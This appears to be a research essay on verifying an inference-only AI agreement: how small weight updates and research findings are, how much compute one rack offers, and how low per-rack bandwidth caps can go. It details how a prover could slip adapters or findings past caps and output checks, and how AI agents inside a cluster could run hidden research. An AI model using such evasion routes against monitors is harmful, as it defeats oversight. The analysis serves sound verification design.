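Reinforcement learning often changes far fewer. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, summarise earlier findings that its updates are confined to small parts of the network. But this alone does not make an update tiny, because the recipient has to know which weights changed as well as their new values. For *n* weights of which a fraction *p* change, in no predictable pattern, and *b* bits for each new value, the total is about

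*n* × [*H*(*p*) + *pb*] bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A weight update must identify which weights changed and give their new values. For a model with a trillion weights and 8-bit values, the update is about 160 gigabytes if 10% of the weights change and 20 gigabytes if 1% change. Sending the 20-gigabyte update at 5 kilobits per second would take about a year.

Updates become much smaller if the developer restricts what training can change in the first place. The standard method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition called an adapter. A model's weights are arranged in matrices. For a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the new matrix is

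*W*′ = *W* + *AB*

where *A* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *B* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small. Training adjusts only *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. With 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 1, that is 8,192 numbers instead of about 17 million.

Rinberg and colleagues give 10 to 200 megabytes as a typical size for an adapter. At the smallest rank, an adapter for the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 has about three million numbers, or six megabytes at 16 bits each, while the full model is 16 gigabytes. Despite their small size, adapters can achieve much of what training the full model does. Yin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that LoRA is competitive with full training in reinforcement learning, and *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites substantial gains in reasoning from training a small number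 of parameters.

### How small a reinforcement learning update can be

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed a method called TinyLoRA to find out how far this can go. The new matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

*U*, Σ and *V* come from a standard decomposition of the original matrix *W*, and the matrices *P*₁ to *P*ᵤ are random but fixed in advance. Training changes only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ. Anyone with the original model and the same random matrices can rebuild the whole update from these few numbers. Different parts of the model can also share the same numbers, so the update can be as small as one number.

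Morris and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems. The table gives their scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and their average scores on six mathematics tests, including GSM8K. The sizes assume two bytes per number.

| Model | Numbers trained | Size of update | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | none | – | 76.0 | 32.7 |
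| | 16 | 32 bytes | 80.9 | 37.1 |
| | 504 | 1 KB | 86.1 | 46.1 |
| | all | 6.2 GB | 87.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | – | 88.2 | 40.3 |
| | 13 | 26 bytes | 91.8 | 50.1 |
| | 196 | 392 bytes | 92.2 | 53.2 |
| | 392 | 784 bytes | 92.2 | 54.4 |
| | all | 15.2 GB | 91.7 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | none | – | 65.5 | 37.2 |
| | 392 | 784 bytes | 86.0 | 52.8 |
| | 100,352 | 201 KB | 87.0 | 55.0 |
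| | all | 15.2 GB | 90.2 | 59.5 |

On the 7B-Instruct model, a 784-byte update achieved about 95% of the average gain from training all 7.6 billion weights. On the specialised mathematics model, it achieved only about 70%, and even a 201-kilobyte update scored four and a half points below full training. Morris and colleagues took the scores for untrained and fully trained models from earlier work, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

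Their best-known result is a score of 91% on GSM8K with a 26-byte update. The untrained model scored 76% in the experiment behind that result but 88.2% in the table, and measured from the higher figure, the gain is less than four points. The results on harder tests are more convincing. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, an update of the same size raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, while full training reached 78.2%.

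The effect also depends on the model and the kind of training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen for the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did. With 13 trained numbers, supervised fine-tuning reached 83% on GSM8K, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning.

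Morris and colleagues explain this by the amount of useful information in each kind of training. A model trained on written solutions has to absorb many details that don't matter along with those that do. In reinforcement learning, the useful signal is the score, which carries at most one bit if it only records whether an answer was right. Their GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, so its 90,000 scores contained at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. By the same calculation, a much larger run with 100 million scored attempts would yield at most 12.5 megabytes. Real updates are usually much larger than this limit, but their size is a poor measure of how much the model learned.

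*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA for a different purpose, to derive mathematical guarantees about performance on new problems. Such a guarantee is possible when a short update does well in training, because an update of a few bytes is too small to memorise the answers to thousands of training problems.

These results probably do not mean that a few hundred bytes can carry new knowledge. A 26-byte update can select only one of 2²⁰⁸ possible changes to a model, too few to encode even a page of unfamiliar facts. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already knew the mathematics and learned mainly to answer in a different style, such as at greater length. They tested only mathematics, on models with at most a few billion weights. In their experiments, larger models needed smaller updates to approach the performance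 of full training, and Morris and colleagues expect this trend to continue up to a trillion weights. It is also unknown how small an update could carry the gains from a long reinforcement learning run at a leading company, which may teach skills that the original model lacked.

### From weights to training results

The table compares the transfer times for full weights and for updates through a single perimeter.

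| Item | Size | At 1 kb/s | At 5 kb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights, 8 bits each | 1 TB | 254 years | 51 years |
| 70 billion weights, 8 bits each | 70 GB | 18 years | 3.5 years |
| Mid-sized adapter | 100 MB | 9 days | 44 hours |
| Smallest standard adapter for Llama 3 8B | 6 MB | 13 hours | 2.7 hours |
| TinyLoRA update, 392 numbers | 784 bytes | 6 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| TinyLoRA update, 13 numbers | 26 bytes | 0.2 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

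The results of training may be small enough to leak even when the full weights are too big. A large model takes up about a terabyte, and the remaining channels in a well-monitored pod may carry much less than that in the time that matters. But someone who already has the old model needs only enough information to reconstruct the new one from it. For an adapter, that information is thousands of times smaller than the full weights, and for the smallest updates it is at least hundreds of millions of times smaller.

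The verifier would have to limit a pod's total leakage to about 25 bits per second to keep a 100-megabyte adapter inside it for a year. MIRI's proposed tolerance of a few kilobits per second is more than a hundred times higher. For a 784-byte update, the limit would be 0.0002 bits per second, 500 times lower than the lowest threshold in the Orange Book. The verifier would have to hinder the hidden work itself, as with other very short messages.

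Compressing outputs does not solve the problem either. Rinberg and colleagues consider an organisation that runs a public model with a private 100-megabyte adapter and sends out a gigabyte of data a day. A thief who could use all of that bandwidth would have the adapter in 2.4 hours. With the researchers' text compression, the theft would take between half a day and a day.

### Who already has the base model

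An update is useless without the model it modifies. This protects companies against many outside thieves, who have neither the weights nor the adapter. It protects much less against a prover, who normally owns the model and could easily have kept a copy before the agreement began. If the base model is open, anyone can download it. Other pods that serve the same approved model also hold it, although they would still have to receive the update and run it undetected.

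To run the updated model outside the perimeter, a prover also needs chips there, but not many. According to MIRI, a modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest frontier models. One undeclared rack could therefore run a model produced by a much larger hidden training effort, though it could not serve millions of people.

The recipient lacks the base model in two main cases. In the first, the prover trains a model from scratch inside the cluster, or changes one so heavily that the difference is nearly as large as the weights. The prover then has to send out the full model, which a tight bandwidth limit can delay for years. In the second, the model is approved but its weights have never existed outside monitored facilities, for example because the parties trained it together under the agreement. Inspectors would have to guard those weights from the first training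 step, because if a copy leaked even once, every later update could be small.

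## Carrying out experimental results and research insights

The smallest weight updates fit in a few dozen bytes, but they are useful only to someone who has the base model. Findings from a training run can be just as short, and researchers can apply them to other models. Clymer gave this as a reason inference-only checks might slow the training of large models without slowing AI research much, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* Developers could train thousands of smaller models in parallel, one in each rack, and send out only the results.

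The argument has four premises:

1. A hidden training run yields a finding.
2. The finding fits in a few kilobytes.
3. Any bandwidth cap that leaves inference usable lets a few kilobytes out.
4. The finding is worth having.

The claims about size and bandwidth are hard to dispute. It is much less certain how good the findings from a hidden run can be and how valuable they are to the prover.

### How much data a finding takes up

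The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how short real findings can be. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) set the task of training a language model with 124 million weights on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls to 3.28. This took 45 minutes in May 2024 and 81.2 seconds two years later. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students set the 81.2-second record by changing about 15 lines of code, or roughly a kilobyte. Part of the model was adding information to each token that the token already carried, so the students subtracted the redundant part and let the model learn how much to subtract.

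The contest's best-known product is Muon, a method for turning gradients into changes to the weights. Its core is 14 lines long and takes up about 400 bytes.

A recipe can be even shorter. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents that carried out about 10,000 training runs on another track of the contest. The company summarizes the winning recipe in about 250 characters, with a few names of techniques and about a dozen numbers. The summary can be this short because the recipient can look up the techniques. A table of the settings and scores of all 10,000 runs, at 20 bytes per run, would take up 200 kilobytes.

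Some findings fit in a single bit. For example, the field took nearly three years to settle whether a transformer, the standard design for language models, should normalise its internal signals before or after each processing step. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) revisited this question and found results that favoured normalising before each step.

Data sets are larger, but a good one can still be small. *s1* (2025) presents 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning, selected from 59,000. Each example has between 667 and 7,850 tokens, according to *Z1* (2025), so at 17 bits per token the whole set takes up 1.4 to 17 megabytes. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost of training a 32-billion-weight model on this set at about seven GPU-hours, or a few tens of dollars. If the recipient already had the 59,000 candidates, a list of the 1,000 to keep would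 take only about 7,300 bits, less than a kilobyte.

| Finding | Size | Time at 1 bit/s | Time at 1 kb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two designs is better | 1 bit | 1 second | 1 millisecond |
| Final loss of one run | 4 bytes | 32 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Recipe made of known techniques | 250 bytes | 33 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Core of the Muon method | 400 bytes | 53 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Code change of 15 lines | 1 KB | 2.2 hours | 8 seconds |
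| Table of 10,000 runs | 200 KB | 19 days | 27 minutes |
| Reasoning data set of 1,000 examples | 1.4–17 MB | 4 months–4 years | 3–37 hours |

A short message helps only if the recipient can act on it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce successive speedrun records from descriptions ranging from pseudocode to miniature papers. The agents struggled to reproduce the gains. Those were 2025 models, and by May 2026 Prime Intellect's agents were building on other people's records and beating them. A sender can also avoid the problem by sending the code itself, which is hardly longer than a description.

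### What one rack can train

Clymer imagined each rack training a model about the size of GPT-3 every few hours. That is much too fast. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. A modern rack performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so it would need

3 × 10²³ / (3 × 10¹⁷) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

With some interruptions, the rack would take closer to two weeks. To finish in four hours, it would have to be about 70 times faster. Clymer assumed a slower rack, equivalent to about 100 H100s, which would take about five weeks.

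The remark is more plausible if it means a model as capable as GPT-3, because training methods have improved since 2020. The computation needed to reach a given capability falls each year, with estimates that include factors of 1.5 and 3. Over six years, these rates reduce the computation by a factor of about 11 or about 730, which shortens the rack's time to about a day or 23 minutes. The wide range reflects a disagreement about whether the same improvements help small and large models equally.

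In one hour, a rack performs about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, as many as one H100 performs in 300 hours. This is enough for any one of the following:

- One model with three billion weights, trained on 60 billion tokens. This assumes 20 tokens per weight and six operations per weight for each token.
- About 12 models at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. In a January 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Andrej Karpathy reported training one in 3.04 hours on eight H100s.
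- About 40 repeats of the training on the 1,000 reasoning examples.
- About 1,700 speedrun attempts at the May 2026 record pace.

The first figure assumes that the chips run at full speed. They usually run well below it, so this model might take two or three hours. The other figures come from actual running times.

A rack-hour is also a lot of computation by the standards of past research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computation behind the papers that introduced standard training techniques. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 4% of a rack-hour. With the experiments for four other widely used techniques, the total is about 8.3 × 10²⁰, which still fits within one rack-hour at full speed. Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs used about 14,000 H200 chip-hours, equivalent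 to roughly two days on one rack.

### Getting the experiment in and a reliable answer out

A hidden effort has to bring in code and data before it can produce any results. The code needs little bandwidth, since a new experiment may change only a few lines. The data is much larger. A speedrun record from early 2025 used 0.73 billion training tokens, or about 1.6 gigabytes, which would take over four hours to bring in at 100 kilobytes per second and nearly five months at 1 kilobit per second. The 60 billion tokens for the three-billion-weight model would take 15 days even at the higher rate, although the training takes only an hour or so.

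But the data mostly has to be brought in only once, because researchers usually keep it fixed while they compare methods, and the speedrun's rules require this. A limit on incoming data therefore delays the start of a research programme more than it slows each experiment, unless the verifier also wipes the machines' storage. The limit works better against research on the data itself, where each experiment may need a new data set.

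Results are also noisy. Two runs of the same code can end with slightly different losses, and the effect of a new idea may be smaller than that difference. If single runs vary with a standard deviation σ, the average of *n* runs has a standard error of

σ / √*n*,

so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs. Jordan's rules require enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. The Yale students did ten. Their average was 3.27865 with a standard deviation of 0.00105, which put it about four standard errors below the target.

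These repeats take computing time but almost no bandwidth. Ten runs take less than 14 minutes on eight chips, and the sender needs to report only the average. The many failures use more resources, since the students tried a couple of dozen ideas and most made the results worse.

Small models also need careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues tested whether small training runs reveal a scaling law, a formula that predicts how loss falls as models grow. They could see no law with four combinations of settings at each model size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. For their one-bit answer about normalisation, they trained about 1,500 models with between 4 million and 134 million weights. Together, these used about as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion weights, which would take around half a rack-hour at 20 tokens per weight. So noise and tuning increase the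 compute needed for a hidden finding, but at this scale they don't make it infeasible.

### Caps and output checks

Clymer estimated that 100 kilobytes per second per rack is close to the lowest bandwidth limit that would not interfere with current inference. At that rate, a one-kilobyte code change takes a hundredth of a second to transfer. A verifier can further reduce the bandwidth available for hidden data by recomputing a sample of the outputs. By Clymer's estimate, existing prototypes still leave room for hidden data in about 1% of the output, and a verifier should aim for less than 0.01%.

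0.01% of the full 100 kilobytes per second is 10 bytes per second. At that rate, the code change would take under two minutes, the table of 10,000 runs under six hours, and the reasoning data set between two days and three weeks. Clymer proposed the 0.01% threshold to block the rollouts of a large reinforcement learning run. It may well do that, but it delays a finding by very little.

Output checks might also expose the sender, though this is unlikely for a single finding because it needs so few messages. At the one-in-a-thousand sampling rate from the earlier example, a finding split into ten messages has about a 1% chance of detection. A long research programme that sends 1,000 messages has about a 63% chance.

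A researcher who has seen a result can remember it and take it out without using the network. Interviews and whistleblower programmes may therefore be more useful here than a tighter bandwidth cap.

### Whether small experiments find important advances

A hidden rack is valuable only if methods that work in its experiments also work in much larger models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found little sign that new methods change how quickly models improve with scale. If that is right, a method that halves the compute needed to train a small model should also roughly halve the compute needed to train a large one.

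Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, disagree. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation used in 2023, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352.

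By this estimate, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88% of the gains between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help large models much more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on computing power also makes such advances harder to discover, because they can look unimpressive in a small test.

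This is the best evidence that confining researchers to small experiments would slow them down, but it has weaknesses. The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation and is sensitive to how well the LSTMs were tuned. The transformers' growing advantage was also already visible in these experiments, even though the models had at most 29 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues did know what to look for, which a researcher with a new idea would not.

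Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic about small experiments. With enough tuning, they found scaling laws in models with as few as four million weights. Their predictions held for models about ten times larger, but beyond that, small errors grew quickly. They recommend using small experiments to understand how a design behaves as it grows, not just to pick the design with the lowest predicted loss. Their method does not cover changes to the training data, because a lower loss on different data doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model.

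The speedrun supports both views. Muon came out of this contest for tiny models, and Zhao and colleagues report that it later helped train much larger ones. But Jordan accepts that some of the contest's other tricks probably won't scale, so a small experiment can promote a bad idea. It can also miss a good one. The Yale students tried several optimisers that need more than the contest's roughly 1,500 steps to take effect, and suspected that these might work in longer runs.

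Barnett's survey suggests that small experiments have been enough to develop many useful ideas. Of the 36 techniques it covers, all used to pre-train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, about half could have been developed with no more computation than was used to train GPT-2, or on no more than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no training, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, which researchers can check without training a whole model.

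Barnett counted only the experiments in the original papers, leaving out unpublished failures and later tests at larger scale. Among techniques that needed significant computation, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the typical new technique in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy one rack for more than five weeks.

The experiments these studies call "small" need far less compute than a rack can provide. The 2023 budget in the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues is 1.3 × 10²² operations, which a rack performs in about 12 hours. In a month, it performs about 8 × 10²³. Judging by Barnett's comparison, leading models of 2025 took roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, which would take one rack between one and ten years. Researchers with a hidden rack could probably discover something like the transformer's advantage, but they could not confirm that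 a new method works at the current frontier.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The paper adds that people outside the companies know little about what those experiments consist of. Many would fit in separate racks if most of them are small, but if most of the computing goes to a few very large tests, bandwidth caps would obstruct those tests as they would an ordinary large training run.

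Economic estimates disagree on the same question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to data on AI companies. In the first, additional research labour can largely make up for a shortage of computing power. The second assumes that progress depends on experiments at the frontier, and in that model additional labour can hardly make up for the shortage.

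### Where a finding would pay off

A better training method is useful only to someone with chips to train on. While the agreement holds, declared clusters can't be used openly for training, so a better method would mainly help those with undeclared compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that more efficient algorithms could eventually make it possible to train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. It cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

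If undeclared chips make up 0.1% of the world's computing power, training has to become 1,000 times more efficient before they can do what all the world's chips could do at the start. This takes a little over six years if efficiency triples every year, and less than two if it grows 60-fold every year. At 1.5-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for small-scale training, it takes 17 years. All of these rates come from a period when companies could experiment freely, so progress under an agreement should be slower, though hidden experiments would make up some of the difference.

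A finding also keeps its value until training resumes. Under Plan A, a company that secretly ran experiments during the inference-only stage would start the next stage ahead, although the plan's disclosure rules would reduce this advantage if the company complied.

However, a prover with undeclared chips may not need the declared cluster for small experiments. Clymer estimates that Google alone had the equivalent of about three million H100s in late 2025. The equivalent of 3,000 H100s, 0.1% of that total, would fit in ten modern racks and could repeat Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs in about five hours. Preventing the same work in declared clusters would then gain the verifier very little.

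The declared cluster matters more for research that needs many medium-sized experiments. Ten racks could complete ten training runs every two weeks, each using as much computation as GPT-3's. A prover who secretly used a tenth of a fleet as large as Google's would have about 1,000 racks and could complete 1,000 such runs in that time. Preventing this kind of work would be the greatest benefit of inference-only verification. A bandwidth cap does little to stop it, because the racks would not have to send gradients to each other and each result would be a tiny amount of data.

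*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about hardware controls in general. It argues that strict controls would not stop progress in language models, because some improvements help even models trained with little computation. The controls could still slow progress, particularly if the largest improvements need large experiments.

### If AI systems do the research

When people outside the cluster direct the research, code has to go in and results have to come out for each round of experiments. AI systems running inside could choose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results over many rounds without any of this traffic crossing the perimeter, then send out a recipe at the end. Most of this work is ordinary inference, which the rules might allow, and only the training runs would clearly violate them.

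Prime Intellect's agents worked in roughly this way for two weeks, although they had access to outside sources. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, reduced the number of training steps needed to reach the target from 2,990, the best human result, to 2,930. They were good at tuning settings and combining known methods but poor at inventing new ones. When the company required original ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline. Much of their progress came from methods that human contestants had recently published. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work.

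Isolating the cluster would cut such agents off from new outside ideas, but a prover could send in a summary of a few kilobytes. Newer models have since replaced both models in the experiment, so the older models' lack of originality is weak evidence about what AI researchers can do now.

Clymer thinks AI-driven research could undermine the whole approach, because AI systems might find training methods that need far less communication. Clymer therefore expects strict verification to gain at least a year under ordinary conditions, but writes that "all bets are off" if an agreement begins during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve AI very rapidly. Clymer considers it plausible that the limits would still cause a major slowdown.

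Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI progress might not keep accelerating, because faster AI researchers may still have to wait for experiments, and progress may stall once they have exhausted the improvements that are easy to test. In their model, AI progress becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise on an index of model capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising.

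An inference-only cluster would have plenty of computing power for AI researchers to think with, but few chances to train anything. If a lack of experiments is what limits their progress, the verifier can slow the research by limiting how much hidden training the chips can do, even if every result gets out. If AI researchers can make progress with very few experiments, undeclared chips may be enough to run them, and checks on declared clusters would slow the research much less.

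## How low a bandwidth cap can go while inference continues

A bandwidth cap can hinder separate racks from training one model together, though it does little to stop a short finding from leaving the perimeter. A tighter cap hinders hidden training more, so a verifier wants the lowest cap that still lets the owner serve users. Proposals range from 100 kilobytes per second for each rack to 125 megabytes per second, mostly because they make different assumptions about how busy the racks are and whether users send text or images.

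### Where the cap sits

A large model does not fit on one chip. As Sarbakysh and Moskvin explain, operators spread it over dozens or even a few hundred chips, which pass intermediate results to one another for every token. Capping bandwidth between those chips would stop inference as well as training, so the perimeter where the cap applies has to enclose at least one complete copy of the model. Separate copies do not need to communicate while they serve users, so a cap between them mainly affects training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also treats the links between chips as important to verify, because training the most advanced systems depends on fast links.

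A perimeter can also be too large. A cap would be cheapest at the edge of a data centre, where a few fibres carry all traffic to and from the outside world, but the chips inside could still train together at full speed. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that some of Google's pods contain more than 9,000 chips, enough for a frontier training run whose traffic never crosses the pod's outer links. A single rack is a convenient size in between. It can hold a very large model, and the cables leaving it are much easier for inspectors to reach than the dense copper wiring inside.

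### Cables, limiting devices and software

According to Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, links between racks currently run at 100 to 800 gigabits per second, and 1,600-gigabit links will arrive during 2026. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes per second, 50,000 times what a cap of one megabyte per second would allow.

The crudest way to cap bandwidth is to remove the fast cables. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing them with copper connections that run at internet speeds, such as 100 megabytes per second. The owner cannot undo this with software, and inspectors can see whether the fast cables are gone. A much lower limit requires a device on the remaining cable that counts bytes and holds back the excess. Clymer thought governments could securely implement either measure with a year of preparation.

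Such a device does not have to read the traffic, which can stay encrypted, so it is easier for two parties that distrust each other to accept. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a limiter on the outward link of every pod, though the company has not yet built this design. If neither side trusts the other's hardware, each can install its own limiter in series, and the stricter one sets the rate.

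Amodo Design has prototyped a limiter for a single tray, the slide-in unit that holds a few of a rack's chips. It runs on a data processing unit (DPU), a small programmable computer on a machine's network connection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take the prototype's success as further evidence that bandwidth limits are workable. According to NVIDIA, which makes DPUs, a DPU can operate in a mode that treats the machine it serves as untrusted. The machine can use the DPU as an ordinary network card but can't access the software that manages it. The verifier then doesn't have to trust the owner's operating system, but still has to stop the owner from tampering with the DPU or adding another connection.

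A limiter on a tray's network port does not affect the copper links between trays in the same rack. This helps the owner, because inference on a large model needs those links, but it also means the chips in one rack can still train together.

Monitoring software is the cheapest and weakest option. The owner's machines report how much data they send, and an alarm goes off above an agreed threshold, but nothing physically limits the traffic.

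All of these limits are far stricter than one proposed for finding secret clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* suggests that a treaty should count machines as one cluster if the links between them total more than 25 gigabits (about three gigabytes) per second. That threshold is 25 times the loosest cap proposed for inference.

### How much traffic inference produces

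The traffic a rack needs is the number of tokens it handles per second times the number of bytes per token. Estimates of both differ widely.

Clymer started from Google's total use. The company processed about 480 trillion text tokens a month and had the equivalent of about three million H100 chips, or 30,000 racks of 100 each. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the average is

480 × 10¹² / (2.6 × 10⁶ × 30,000) ≈ 6,000 tokens per second per rack.

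The post mistakenly gives 12 billion tokens per second, but its final figure of 20 kilobytes per second, or a little over three bytes per token, is about right. Clymer's cap of 100 kilobytes per second is five times as high.

This average probably understates what a working inference rack needs, because it spreads the tokens over all of Google's chips, including those that were training models or doing other work. If only a fifth of the chips were serving text, each of their racks would have averaged the full 100 kilobytes per second, leaving no spare capacity for busier hours.

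Sarbakysh and Moskvin based their calculation on hardware capacity, using 10,000 tokens per second as a rough upper estimate for one chip running DeepSeek-R1. At that rate and two bytes per token, 72 chips would produce about 1.4 megabytes per second.

Lucid Computing looked for the worst legitimate case. Its example is a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips serving a model with six trillion weights, of which 400 billion take part in processing each token. At two operations per active weight, each token of a prompt takes 8 × 10¹¹ operations. If the rack works at half its maximum speed, it can take in at most

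3.6 × 10¹⁷ / (8 × 10¹¹) = 450,000 tokens per second.

A rack that takes in about 450,000 tokens per second receives 1.8 megabytes per second of plain text at four bytes per token, or five to six with encryption and formatting. Images take 50 to 150 bytes for each token the model derives from them, so a rack processing mostly images could take in 30 to 60 megabytes per second. The rack sends out one or two megabytes per second for text, or about ten if it returns embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. An AI system estimated these figures, and nobody has tested them on a real cluster.

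A fourth estimate shows that message formatting can make up almost all of the traffic. Cankaya scaled DeepSeek's published serving rates to a pod of 256 older chips and got 385,000 output tokens per second. In a common format for streaming answers, each token travels in its own message with an identifier, a timestamp and the name of the model. A message containing just the word "Hello" takes 228 characters. At 250 bytes per token, the pod would send 96 megabytes per second, while the tokens alone, at 17 bits each, would need about 0.8 megabytes per second.

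| Estimate | Chips | Tokens per second | Bytes per token | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer, average load | about 100 H100 equivalents | 6,000 | about 3 | 20 KB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, high load | 72 | 720,000 | 2 | 1.4 MB/s |
| Lucid Computing, plain text in | 72 | 450,000 | 4 | 1.8 MB/s |
| Lucid Computing, images in | 72 | up to 450,000 | 50–150 | 30–60 MB/s |
| Cankaya, streamed text out | 256 | 385,000 | 250 | 96 MB/s |

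An owner can strip the message formatting from the rack's traffic without losing anything useful. The rack could send only token IDs, and a server outside the perimeter could turn them into formatted messages. Lucid Computing's full-load rack would then receive just under one megabyte of text per second and send about 0.2 megabytes. One megabyte per second is therefore close to the lowest cap that wouldn't interfere with a busy text-only rack.

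The figure also depends on the model, because one that needs a tenth as much computation per token can process ten times as many tokens on the same chips. A cap that suits the largest approved model could therefore slow down smaller, cheaper models, which many users may prefer.

### Why the proposed caps differ a thousandfold

Lucid Computing recommends a cap of one gigabit, or 125 megabytes, per second in each direction. This is 1,250 times Clymer's figure. The gap breaks down as follows:

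- **Load.** Lucid Computing assumes about 73 times as many tokens per second. A factor of roughly three comes from a newer, faster rack. The rest comes mostly from using the maximum load instead of an average over all of Google's chips.
- **Content.** At 60 megabytes per second, the image-heavy case needs about 41 times as many bytes per token as Clymer's text.
- **Margin.** Lucid Computing doubles its estimate, while Clymer multiplies by five. This narrows the gap by a factor of about 2.4.

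The table compares the caps, including an intermediate one of ten megabytes per second. The last column gives the time to load a terabyte of model weights if the cap applies to loading.

| Cap per rack or node | Proposed by | What fits under it | Time to load 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s | Clymer | Text at Google's average load | 116 days |
| 1 MB/s | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Text at full load, without packaging | 12 days |
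| 10 MB/s | – | Text at full load, with ordinary packaging | 28 hours |
| 125 MB/s | Lucid Computing | Heavy use of images at full load | 2.2 hours |

Lucid Computing calculates that hidden training across racks speeds up in proportion to the bandwidth cap. The company therefore advises against choosing a round number from ordinary network practice, such as ten gigabits, which would eliminate nine-tenths of the slowdown.

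The averaging period also matters. Lucid Computing would average over 60 seconds, which allows a single burst of 7.5 gigabytes. That is enough for many large adapters but far too little for a frontier model.

A verifier could also set separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, which none of these proposals does. Users who ask questions about pictures send a lot of data but receive mostly text, so a rack that serves them might need 60 megabytes per second inward and much less than 1 megabyte per second outward. Limits close to those rates would slow an outgoing transfer of weights or an exchange of gradients far more than a single cap of 125 megabytes per second, without affecting the users.

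### A test on four chips

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether a simple traffic monitor can distinguish training from inference. They rented two nodes, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each node recorded the traffic every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database, which raised an alarm when traffic exceeded a set threshold.

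The forbidden workloads trained Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller Mixtral model. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, so only some of its weights process each token. The permitted workloads generated text with Llama 2 70B, images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with Stable Diffusion XL, and five-second video clips with Wan2.2.

Training sent about one gigabyte per second between the nodes in one comparison, and two to three in others. Text inference averaged about ten kilobytes per second, around 100,000 times less. The ratio depends on the inference load, which was light, with one request every two seconds in the runs that compared text with images. But the paper's calculation for full-size hardware gives a similar ratio. If a 72-chip node trained DeepSeek-R1 with a step every ten seconds, it would send and receive about 260 gigabytes per second in total, compared with 1.4 megabytes per second for inference.

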